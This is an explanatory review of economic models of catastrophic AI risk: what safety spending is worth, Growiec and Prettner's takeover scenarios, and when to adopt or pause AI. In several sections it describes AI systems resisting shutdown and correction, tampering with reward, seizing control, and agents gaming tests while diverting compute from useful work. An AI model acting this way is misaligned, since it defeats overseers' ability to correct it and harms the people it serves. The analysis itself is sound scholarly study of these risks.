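In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of preventive measures would pass the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety and air pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they derive a combined risk of 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

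Their measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that together these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

- A catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population, so a reduction of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
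- At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted by 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, which exceeds the cost.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. The monetary assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to the package. With a more usual value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate of the reduction, the benefit is 20 times the cost.

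The weak step in the argument is the estimated reduction in risk. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match everything known about ours, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Jones's baseline function, applied to $400 billion, gives a reduction of less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of theirs. Some gap is expected, because they chose cheap, specific measures and included pandemics and nuclear war. But neither estimate is based on evidence about how much safety spending reduces risk.

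Their argument also supports less spending on AI than the headline sum suggests. Up to $10 billion of the package, or about $1 billion a year, goes to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest pays for defences against pandemics. On their assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000. This is an easy test to pass, but it doesn't show whether spending a hundred times as much would be worthwhile.

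Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their case for safety spending. If the loss of all future people is an overwhelming moral loss, tiny reductions in risk would justify extreme sacrifices today, and voters would throw out a government that demanded them. They also think a government following an ordinary cost-benefit test would lower existential risk by almost as much as one that counted future generations, because the best measures already pass the test and each measure makes the next less useful. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would lower the total by 0.5 percentage points, but by only 0.25 if early detection had already halved the second.

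### Who would pay

Safety measures taken by one country also benefit others. Shulman and Thornley note that a measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points for $1 trillion would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Chevalier comments on Jones's chapter in the same volume. She calls his core conclusion, that society should invest significantly against the danger, seemingly incontrovertible. Her main concern is who would do the spending, which he does not say. She also doubts that Covid or the value of a statistical life can predict what a government would pay. In both cases, much of the protection goes to the people who give something up for it. Those who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own risk most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that paid to prevent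 extinction could not reserve the protection for its own people.

Chevalier compares AI with asteroid defence, which also protects countries that pay nothing. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of the nearby objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but at first provided hardly any money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a spacecraft changed an asteroid's path. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier estimates that this effort implies a value of about $0.75 million for an American life, which would be low enough to overturn Jones's result. Even in his original equation, the best level of spending at that value is zero if the risk is 1%.

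A price of $0.75 million for each life saved shows that Americans value a life at that much or more. It shows that they value it at no more than that only if they turned down further protection at a similar price, so Chevalier has to assume that extra money would have worked equally well. The years in which NASA's asteroid search went unfunded suggest that Congress did turn down some good bargains. Public indifference was probably not the reason, since only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA in a 2023 Pew survey. Low spending in the past also does not show that low spending is wise, and Chevalier accepts that Jones may be right about what governments should do.

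She expects the politics to be harder for AI. Voters can't easily judge whether spending is adequate when the probability of disaster is a matter of opinion. In the 2026 budget, Congress and the president kept up planetary defence but cut spending on AI risk. If the United States restrains AI development, poorer countries, which gain more from extra income, might go beyond free-riding and develop riskier systems, undoing part of the benefit. She considers the design of institutions that could raise and coordinate such sums a research priority.

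It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. Jones treats it as a purchase separate from AI itself, but Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops. In *I think we will be ok*, an account of the conference where Jones presented the work, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only currently known method is to slow AI progress dramatically. He thinks this won't happen because the economic value of that progress is too high. If he is right, the cost of safety is mostly lost growth, and a budget for researchers would be only a small part of it.

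### What funders and laboratories spend

No one publishes a complete total of AI safety spending. The mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main grant-makers, though its figures are often best guesses and sometimes count the same money twice. Together these grant-makers gave roughly $0.55 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, about 500 times that year's grants.

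According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and venture investors have put about $268 million into safety startups. The laboratories' own spending is harder to measure. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety in a sample week in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. At that rate, if the 6% applied to all of this computing, safety computing would cost around $700 million a year.

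This is a rough guess at one company's effort. It leaves out salaries, and Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. The company also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the share understates the total effort.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That percentage applies only to the model use that the company monitors. It does not mean that a fifth of OpenAI's budget, chips or staff goes to safety, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains.

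| Yearly sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants for AI safety, 2025 | about $0.55 billion |
| Grants for AI safety, expected in 2026 | about $1.8 billion |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | up to $1 billion |
| Jones's rough rule, with matching units | about $50 billion |
| Jones's August 2025 figure | $100 billion |
| 1% of American GDP | about $300 billion |

Even if governments and laboratories together spent five times as much as the grant-makers, the total for 2026 would be about $11 billion, a ninth of the sum that Jones considers easy to justify. But grants alone now exceed Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI. They calculated that the first billion dollars a year was almost certainly worth spending. Justifying the next ten or hundred billion requires an estimate of how much further that money would lower the risk.

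## The view that an AI takeover could make building it a mistake

Jones's calculations assume a probability that AI kills everyone but don't specify how. Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, asks what follows if AI systems take over the decisions that people now make. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, made the argument in words. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, turned it into a set of scenarios and calculated human welfare in several of them. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in extinction or a comparable catastrophe. With the parameter values they consider realistic, a social planner would build transformative AI only if it were almost completely safe.

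### A filter for civilisation

Growiec uses "transformative AI" to mean a system that outperforms people at every task essential to the economy. He calls its arrival a filter, a threshold at which civilisation either speeds up enormously or dies out.

He starts by observing that AI capability grows with computing power. In the data he used, the computing power behind the leading AI models doubled about every six months. He expects firms to keep buying more computing power, because digital products benefit from scale and the winner could dominate nearly every market. The winner would also choose the system's goals. A laboratory may therefore race ahead even if it expects its own system to be unsafe, since a rival might otherwise win.

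Growiec thinks more hardware does not solve alignment. Developers have to specify the right goal in training and make sure the system adopts it, rather than a different goal that also scores well in training. They also have to stop the system from tampering with its own reward and keep it open to correction (corrigibility). Almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to avoid shutdown, resist changes to its goals and gather resources. Developers therefore have to succeed on the first attempt, because they can no longer correct a mistake once the system can outwit them.

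Growiec compares an AI takeover with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people learned to accumulate knowledge far faster than evolution could change them, and now pursue goals of their own. He calls humanity the first advanced intelligence with misaligned goals.

Some critics call spending on such dangers "Pascal's mugging", meaning that its supporters use an enormous imagined payoff to justify paying for a tiny change in probability. Growiec answers that the probability is not tiny, citing Ord's estimate of about 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI this century. Others object that discounting makes distant catastrophes unimportant. Growiec replies that an AI catastrophe may be only one to four decades away. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 20 years from now still counts for 55% as much as one today, and a year of life 40 years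 from now for 30%.

In 2024 he did not recommend stopping AI research. Stopping would give up the benefits of a friendly system, and he thought economic incentives would defeat a ban. He proposed public funding for safety research, regulation of the leading laboratories, international cooperation and possibly a slower pace of research.

The weak step in Growiec's argument is the claim that computing power cannot solve the alignment problem. His evidence was that the problem remained unsolved, that users could talk chatbots out of their safety training, and that simple AI systems had learned to cheat at games. None of this rules out AI systems that do alignment research themselves. Growiec discusses OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power, and objects that the researcher might itself be misaligned. The objection is serious,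 but it makes the outcome depend on whether people can check the researcher's work.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a less absolute version of the same concern. In their model, a given amount of human oversight sustains alignment only up to a limit. Beyond it, alignment decays unless institutions keep expanding their capacity to steer the systems, for example with better tools for observing them. Survival therefore depends on whether safety efforts keep pace over many years, whereas Growiec's filter allows a single attempt.

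### Why explosive growth would require a takeover

Growiec and Klaus Prettner, an economist in Vienna, classify every input to production as hardware or software. Hardware performs physical actions, and software supplies the information that directs them. Human thinking is part of the software, and as long as machines cannot replace all of it, it limits output, however many machines there are.

If AI can do all cognitive work, adding computers also adds software, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Output then becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines (Y = aK) and grows as fast as people or AI systems can build more of them. Growiec and Prettner consider growth of 20% to 30% a year plausible, based on the historical growth of computing capacity, and they test rates from 5% to 40%.

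If people keep the tasks of management, politics and military command, their slow decisions hold back everything else. The authors conclude that a growth explosion requires an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems make the key decisions and people can no longer interfere. Competition pushes firms and armies toward a takeover, because those that keep people in charge fall behind. The authors also expect the takeover to be irreversible and one system to eventually dominate the others.

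They describe the path to catastrophe with four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned system is not corrigible, so that its goals later diverge from human welfare and nobody can correct them. If p₁ and p₂ are each 80%, and p₃ and p₄ are each 10%, p(doom) is about 12%.

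### What each takeover would leave for people

The paper describes one good outcome, called cornucopia, and five ways to fail. Any of these failures can happen to a system that was well aligned at first, if nobody can correct it.

| Scenario | What the AI pursues | Who gets the output | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornucopia | Human welfare, with corrections as knowledge improves | People, after investment in new machines | Grows with no added risk |
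| Indifference | Something else, such as paperclips | The AI's own project | Zero once the AI pursues this goal |
| Goal too narrow | Human consumption, minus something vital such as fresh water or oxygen | People, except for the vital good | Zero, at once or when the AI becomes able to leave the vital good out |
| Goal too wide | Human consumption plus something deadly, such as a new addictive drug | People, plus production of the deadly good | High until production of the deadly good begins, then zero |
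| Mounting side effects | Human consumption, with no regard for the dangers of growth | People | High while people survive, but eventual extinction is certain |
| Breakdown | Its own reward signal, or nothing at all | Nobody, since automated production fails | People must rebuild by hand, and may not survive |

Cornucopia need not be good for everyone. An AI that maximised total welfare might create a vast population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare would aim for a smaller population, and the authors note that it could use methods ranging from birth control to killing. One that maximised the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount. All three are standard definitions of social welfare in economics, so even well-meaning designers could choose a goal that many people would hate to live under.

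### The risk a planner would accept

For the calculation, the authors reduce the failures to three patterns: immediate extinction, extinction at a known later date, and a hazard rate that builds up over time. They measure yearly welfare by

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), or log C when γ equals 1,

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the level below which people die. Utility is zero at subsistence and zero in death. When γ is above 1, it has a ceiling of 1/(γ−1).

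Their baseline sets γ at 1.5, the discount rate ρ at 3% and growth after a takeover at 30% a year. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. Adding up discounted utility over all future time gives 66.43 without the takeover and 66.62 in cornucopia. The ceiling of 2, enjoyed forever, would be worth only 66.67. Explosive growth therefore raises welfare by 0.28%, and the planner should build the AI only if the one-time risk of extinction is below 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. (One passage of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.)

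The result for delayed extinction follows from the same number. At a discount rate of 3%, the years after the next 196 make up 0.28% of the value of the future. The planner would accept a takeover that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years later.

An earlier version of the paper gave results only for γ of 1 and 2. The revision added results for 0.7 and the baseline of 1.5. *Economic Modelling* published it in 2026, according to Growiec's list of publications. The table shows the limits of what the planner accepts at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

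| γ | One-time risk at takeover | Risk of extinction after 50 years | Earliest date for certain extinction | Long-run yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Any | 20 years | 8.9% |
| 1 | 45% | Any | 42 years | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 1.2% | 196 years | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.001% | None | 379 years | 0.00004% |

The figures for extinction after 50 years include a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. At γ = 2, that risk alone is enough to make the planner refuse, regardless of what happens later.

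The paper also considers a hazard rate that keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, and concludes that the planner would never build the AI if γ is 1.5. This is slightly too strong, because the planner would always accept a small enough hazard. By a rough calculation, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.004% in the first year, rising to 0.017% after a century.

They write that a more patient population accepts a higher one-time risk because it puts more weight on the wealthy future. Their results support this consistently only when γ is 1 or less. At γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% cuts the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Jones found the same pattern when γ was above 1.

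### The price of safety

If nobody can stop transformative AI, the planner can still pay to make it safe. The paper calculates the share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain of cornucopia. It reports only the case of γ = 1, because at higher values the planner would refuse the AI or give up almost everything.

With γ at 1, cornucopia is worth 692 units of discounted utility, so a 10% chance of immediate extinction lowers expected utility by 69 units. Giving up a share s of consumption every year lowers utility by −log(1−s)/ρ, which comes to the same 69 units when s is 87.5%. The sacrifice is less painful than it sounds because consumption grows by 30% a year, so people left with an eighth of today's consumption would be back at today's level in seven years.

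The authors associate Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts the danger, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. Even this low risk justifies giving up a quarter of consumption at the baseline rates, and the lowest share in any of their growth and discounting cases is about 12%. They conclude that current underinvestment in alignment is "colossal". That conclusion also requires an estimate of how much the money would lower the risk, which Jones's spending model includes but this calculation omits.

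Real people may also be less willing to pay than the planner. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that a yearly risk of extinction acts like extra impatience, because people are less likely to enjoy what they save for later. Someone who learns that the risk is higher than they thought should discount the future more and so has less reason to invest in protecting it.

How far this paradox holds depends on whether safety spending cuts the hazard rate by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. Suppose the discount rate is 2% and the hazard rate rises from 0.1% to 2% a year. The benefit of cutting the hazard by a hundredth of a percentage point then falls by almost three-quarters. But the benefit of cutting it by a fixed proportion, such as 1%, becomes more than five times as large, and starts to fall only when the hazard exceeds the discount rate. Jones's spending function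 cuts the hazard proportionally, so the paradox would rarely weaken the case for safety in that model.

### How much the payoffs decide

One obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. This matters less for the planner's limits, which the authors calculate without assuming how likely a catastrophe is. The limits depend on the payoffs, one of which is extreme.

The published results imply that today's consumption is 47,000 times subsistence. If today's consumption is the $56,000 a year that Jones uses for the average American, subsistence is about $1.20 a year. When γ is 1.5, people this far above subsistence already have 99.5% of the maximum utility, so even unlimited wealth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration.

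The table repeats the calculation with Jones's value of 6 and leaves the other baseline values unchanged.

| γ | Value of a year of life in the paper | Acceptable one-time risk | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

This changes the paper's main conclusion. The survey medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cites both far exceed the paper's limit of 0.28%, so its planner would refuse the AI whichever median is right. With a year of life worth 6, a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept either risk, and one with γ = 2 would accept 5% and refuse 10%. The decision then does depend on the probability of misalignment. Willingness to pay changes much less. At γ = 1, people would still give up about 80% of consumption to avoid a 10% risk.

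Longer lives would also raise the acceptable risk. The authors count only faster consumption growth as a benefit of cornucopia. Suppose one percentage point of the 3% discount rate reflects people's own risk of dying, and an aligned AI halves that risk. Even with the authors' value of life, the acceptable risk then rises from 0.28% to about 17%. The increase would be smaller for people who feel that their children partly make up for their own deaths, as parents do in the companion paper by Growiec and Prettner.

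Another modeling choice makes the paper's planner too willing to accept risk. In the paper's scenarios, transformative AI speeds up economic growth even if it never takes over, but the calculation gives a world without a takeover only the historical growth rate of 1.75%. If AI under human control brought growth of 5%, the acceptable risk from a takeover would fall to about 0.18% in the paper's calibration. With a year of life worth 6, it would fall from 16% to 10%.

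### Would a misaligned AI spare people?

The authors count permanent disempowerment as doom, but their calculation treats all doom as extinction. On their utility curve, people left with 1% of today's consumption after an AI takeover would keep about 96% of today's utility. If half of all misaligned takeovers ended this way, the acceptable risk would nearly double, to about 0.54%. The curve gives little weight to poverty and has no term for the loss of freedom.

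Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that humans are more likely to survive a misaligned AI than most researchers assume. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, he supposes that the AI puts no weight on human welfare and wants something that people own or produce, such as zinc for paperclips. It can trade for what it wants or steal it.

As long as governments can punish theft, the AI trades. If it is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it limits what it takes so that they stay. If they cannot leave, a patient AI behaves like a far-sighted dictator, taking part of their output but leaving enough for them to keep producing. An AI with no long-term interest in people might still pay them in advance, because they can threaten to produce only what they need to live. People are worse off in each successive case. Thompson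 argues that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and it does not value the future.

All these restraints depend on people producing something the AI wants. In Growiec and Prettner's fully automated economy, output depends on machines, and human labour adds almost nothing. A dictator has no reason to keep taxpayers who produce less than the energy and land they use. Thompson's argument is therefore more convincing for systems that still need human work than for the superintelligence he sets out to analyse.

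In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies a partial loss of control inside ordinary firms. In the model, a firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values both the firm's profit and an apparent achievement that the owner does not care about, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem, and it divides the capacity between them.

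Market prices partly limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. When agents across the economy divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so each agent has a reason to return to it. This effect also depends on people having jobs, because a fully automated economy would have no wages to fall.

A second effect works the other way, because diversion raises the chance of an economy-wide disaster that would destroy part of output. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agent's score on its tests, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive and encourages more diversion. The economy can then settle in either of two states, and consumption is lower in the one with more diversion.

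Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values to judge which state is more likely. The models' central answers imply a single state with little diversion, but their pessimistic scenarios allow much larger losses. This is weak evidence, because the answers are guesses from the same kind of system whose behaviour is in question.

In the version with one industry, firms build too much AI capacity because none of them accounts for the risk it creates for the others. A small, coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off. With two industries, the result can reverse, because more AI in one can raise prices in the other and draw agents in that other industry back to useful work.

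In Pinter's model, owners can also pay to check what their agents do. If all firms check more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents regain part of their incentive to divert, so extra checking alone does not always help. Shifting a little spending from new AI capacity to checking can reduce both diversion and the risk of disaster without lowering useful output.

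## The view that deployment should wait while harms are learned

Growiec and Prettner's planner knows the probability of catastrophe and decides once. But nobody yet knows how harmful AI will be, and some of that uncertainty may resolve over time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how fast society should adopt a powerful technology while still learning about harms it may be unable to undo.

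### The value of waiting

Suppose a new technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of also doing damage of 40 in each period. Suppose adoption is irreversible. The expected net benefit is 10 − 8 = 2 per period, so adopting the technology now is worth 4, which is better than never adopting it.

Waiting is better still if researchers can use the first period to find out whether the technology is harmful. Society then adopts it in the second period only if it is safe, gaining 10, and otherwise loses nothing. Because the technology has an 80% chance of being safe, waiting has an expected value of 8. Society gives up an expected benefit of 2 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 6 in the second.

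The advantage of waiting depends on how much researchers can learn. If they detect a harmful technology with probability s, waiting is worth 2 + 6s, which exceeds the value of adopting at once, 4, only when s is above one-third. With perfect research, society should adopt at once only if the chance of harm is below about 14%, although the expected benefit of doing so is positive for any chance below 25%.

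Economists call the freedom to decide later a real option, which has a value that people lose when they commit. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies considering AI. A company should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment.

### What society learns by waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one. The quality of the old technology, Q_O, grows at the rate g_O, and the quality of the new one, Q_N, grows faster, at g_N. A disaster may reveal that the new technology has harmful uses. From then on, it causes yearly damage of d × Q_N in each sector that uses it, where d differs between sectors. Each of these sectors has a probability η of being stuck with the new technology forever; otherwise, it can return to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such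 as disinformation that weakens democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks.

Society does not know whether a disaster is coming. It starts with a belief μ, the probability that one will eventually happen. If one is coming, it arrives at the rate λ per year. Each quiet year makes society more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

With μ at 20% and λ at 5%, ten quiet years lower the belief to 13%, and forty lower it to 3%.

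In the model, the date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. If no sector used it, society would still learn of the danger on the same date, without suffering any damage. The only loss from waiting is therefore the extra output the technology would have produced. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption about the date by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology becomes widespread.

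### When each sector should switch

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a social planner should use it in a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain in output. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed term is the loss in that case, which is all the output the old technology would have produced plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output, both discounted at the rate ρ.

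The authors illustrate the rule with a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% for the old technology and an even chance that a sector is stuck with the new one. The two technologies start at the same quality, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The initial belief of 20% is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. The new technology grows at 2.6% or 3.8%, based on a forecast of what AI and other automation could add to American growth.

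Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. The time path in their *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the intermediate steps.

| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Share of sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | Share of sectors using the new technology, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
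| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The technology that grows faster starts to spread earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but takes longer to reach every sector. Faster growth makes the technology more useful but also more damaging if it goes wrong. In year 20 of the faster case, the new technology is 43% better than the old one. A sector whose damage would equal its output gains 0.43 of a year's output under the old technology and faces an expected loss of about 0.11, so it should switch. If the damage would be twice the output, the expected loss is about 1.6, so the sector should wait.

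The loss is so large because the damage never ends and grows as fast as the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of permanent damage is 500 times its first-year amount if growth is 3.8%, and about 71 times if growth is 2.6%. When a sector's damage would be smaller than its output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The published abstract includes the condition that the damage has to be large, which was missing from the abstract of the 2023 working paper.

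The planner in this model is risk-neutral (γ = 0), so the caution comes from irreversible damage, whereas in Jones's gamble between growth and extinction it comes from a ceiling on utility. The model excludes cases where expected growth exceeds the discount rate, including the 10% growth that Jones considers, because a risk-neutral planner would then assign infinite value to the future.

Gradual adoption also protects society only if damage stays in the sectors that use the technology. An AI system that escaped control could harm people in every sector, including those that had never adopted it, so with this danger the important decision is whether to build the system.

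### Why firms switch too early

A firm makes the same comparison as the planner but counts only the damage it suffers. In the paper's illustration, a firm in a sector that would cause damage of four times its output counts only twice its output, the square root of four. By the paper's formula, if firms decide, every sector has adopted by about year 30 in the slower case, instead of year 43 under the planner, and by about year 40 in the faster case, instead of year 59.

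Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the most harmful sector might be among the first to adopt it.

A tax on using the technology can correct this if it equals the expected damage that each firm ignores. The right tax therefore differs between sectors, and a regulator would have to know the expected damage in each one. A uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a uniform tax with a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors choose whether to adopt and bars high-risk ones from adopting until a set date. They take the EU's AI Act, which imposes stricter rules on high-risk uses, as a sign that regulators know enough to do this.

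### Pausing to make AI safer

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting improves society's knowledge of the technology but does not change the technology itself. Houlden instead lets a pause lower the risk. He starts from his version of Jones's gamble, in which the economy also grows when the AI is off.

He then assumes that the AI raises growth to 30% a year and that its yearly risk is 1% if society starts now. A six-month pause lowers this risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. He finds that the pause raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and losses are around 0.4%.

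When society can choose the length of the pause, each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by about 10% or 20%. In one of his cases, the best pause is 5 years, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6%. In another, it is 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. He found no reason to pause when γ was higher. In August 2025, he added a note that the code behind these results had missed the best solution in some cases, and that pausing is better in some of those cases.

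To see how much the correction matters, suppose γ = 2, the discount rate is 2% and the risk falls by 10% a year during the pause. If society starts at once, the best plan is to run the AI for 2.4 years, with a total extinction risk of 2.4%. Society does better to pause for about 14 years and then run the AI for six, with a total risk of 1.5%. Compared with never using AI, starting at once raises welfare by 1.2%, and pausing first raises it by 2.2%. People who are already rich lose little when growth comes later, so waiting for a safer system can leave them better off.

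With these values, a pause is worthwhile from its first year if the risk falls by more than about 4% of its level each year. Houlden notes that a pause can reduce the risk only if it comes with investment in safety research.

In Gan's scenario, a laboratory has to cut the monthly risk from the most advanced model by a factor of about 57 to keep it under a set ceiling. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, the risk halves every 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes 34 months. Gan emphasises that nobody has measured this productivity and that regulators would have to write their rules before knowing it.

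A delay may slow later progress less than it seems, because computing power grows while the laboratory waits. In Gan's scenario, it quadruples in a year. A laboratory that would have used half its computing power for development could therefore start a year late and follow the same path with an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research or customers.

### Harms that only use reveals

Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* as Gans 2025) that the case for delay depends on how society learns about harms. He calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning", because evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. His alternative is learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering harm rises with the extent of use and is zero if nobody uses the technology.

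*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms whose costs are hard to assess without real deployment. Laboratory experiments can show that generative AI makes students lose motivation more easily, for example, but not how schools will adapt or what personalised teaching will achieve over many years.

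The numbers from the two-period example show what changes. If harm appears only through use, and society can withdraw the technology, immediate adoption is worth 2 in the first period. By the second period society knows the truth and gains another 8 in expectation, for a total of 10. Adoption now pays whenever the chance of harm is below 40%, even though the first period brings an expected loss above 25%. (The formula in Gans's draft puts this limit at 67% because of a sign error.)

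If adoption is permanent, society should try the technology in some sectors and use the evidence to decide whether to adopt it in the rest. When the chance of discovering harm equals the share of sectors using the technology, the best share is two-thirds. That share is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for full adoption.

| How society learns | If it can withdraw the technology | If adoption is permanent |
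|---|---|---|
| From research, without use | Adopt now, worth 10 | Wait, worth 8 |
| Only from use | Adopt now, worth 10 | Adopt in two-thirds of sectors, worth 4.7 |

A limited trial can be worthwhile even when full adoption has a negative expected value. With a 28% chance of harm, full adoption loses 2.4 over the two periods, but a trial in about 43% of sectors gains 0.3.

In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. He also recommends funding several different AI designs, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the choice of reactor and the industry then found it hard to change to safer or more efficient types.

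### Seeing harm in time to stop it

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than their recommendations suggest. Using a technology is a good way to learn about it if people can observe the harm and reverse it before it is total. Gans writes mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he considers similar to the harms of earlier information technology. He associates catastrophic harm with a future artificial general intelligence.

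Extinction does not meet this condition, because nobody survives to use the evidence. Suppose, in the two-period example, that any use of a harmful technology exposes every sector to the full damage in both periods. A trial then does as much damage as full adoption. Full adoption is still worth 4, and waiting is worth 2 if people learn only from use, so society faces a simple gamble like the one Jones describes. If researchers can learn without using the technology, waiting is again worth 8.

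Most AI systems fall between these extremes. Today's systems make mistakes that people can observe and correct, and that may provide evidence about more powerful systems. Gans notes that laboratory results are reliable only when the process being studied works the same way outside the laboratory. Similarly, lessons from weak systems help only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

The absence of disasters can also mislead. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that when harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic, people grow steadily more optimistic as long as nothing happens. This optimism is justified only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused a disaster by then. If only systems more capable than any yet built are dangerous, years without a disaster are very little evidence of safety.

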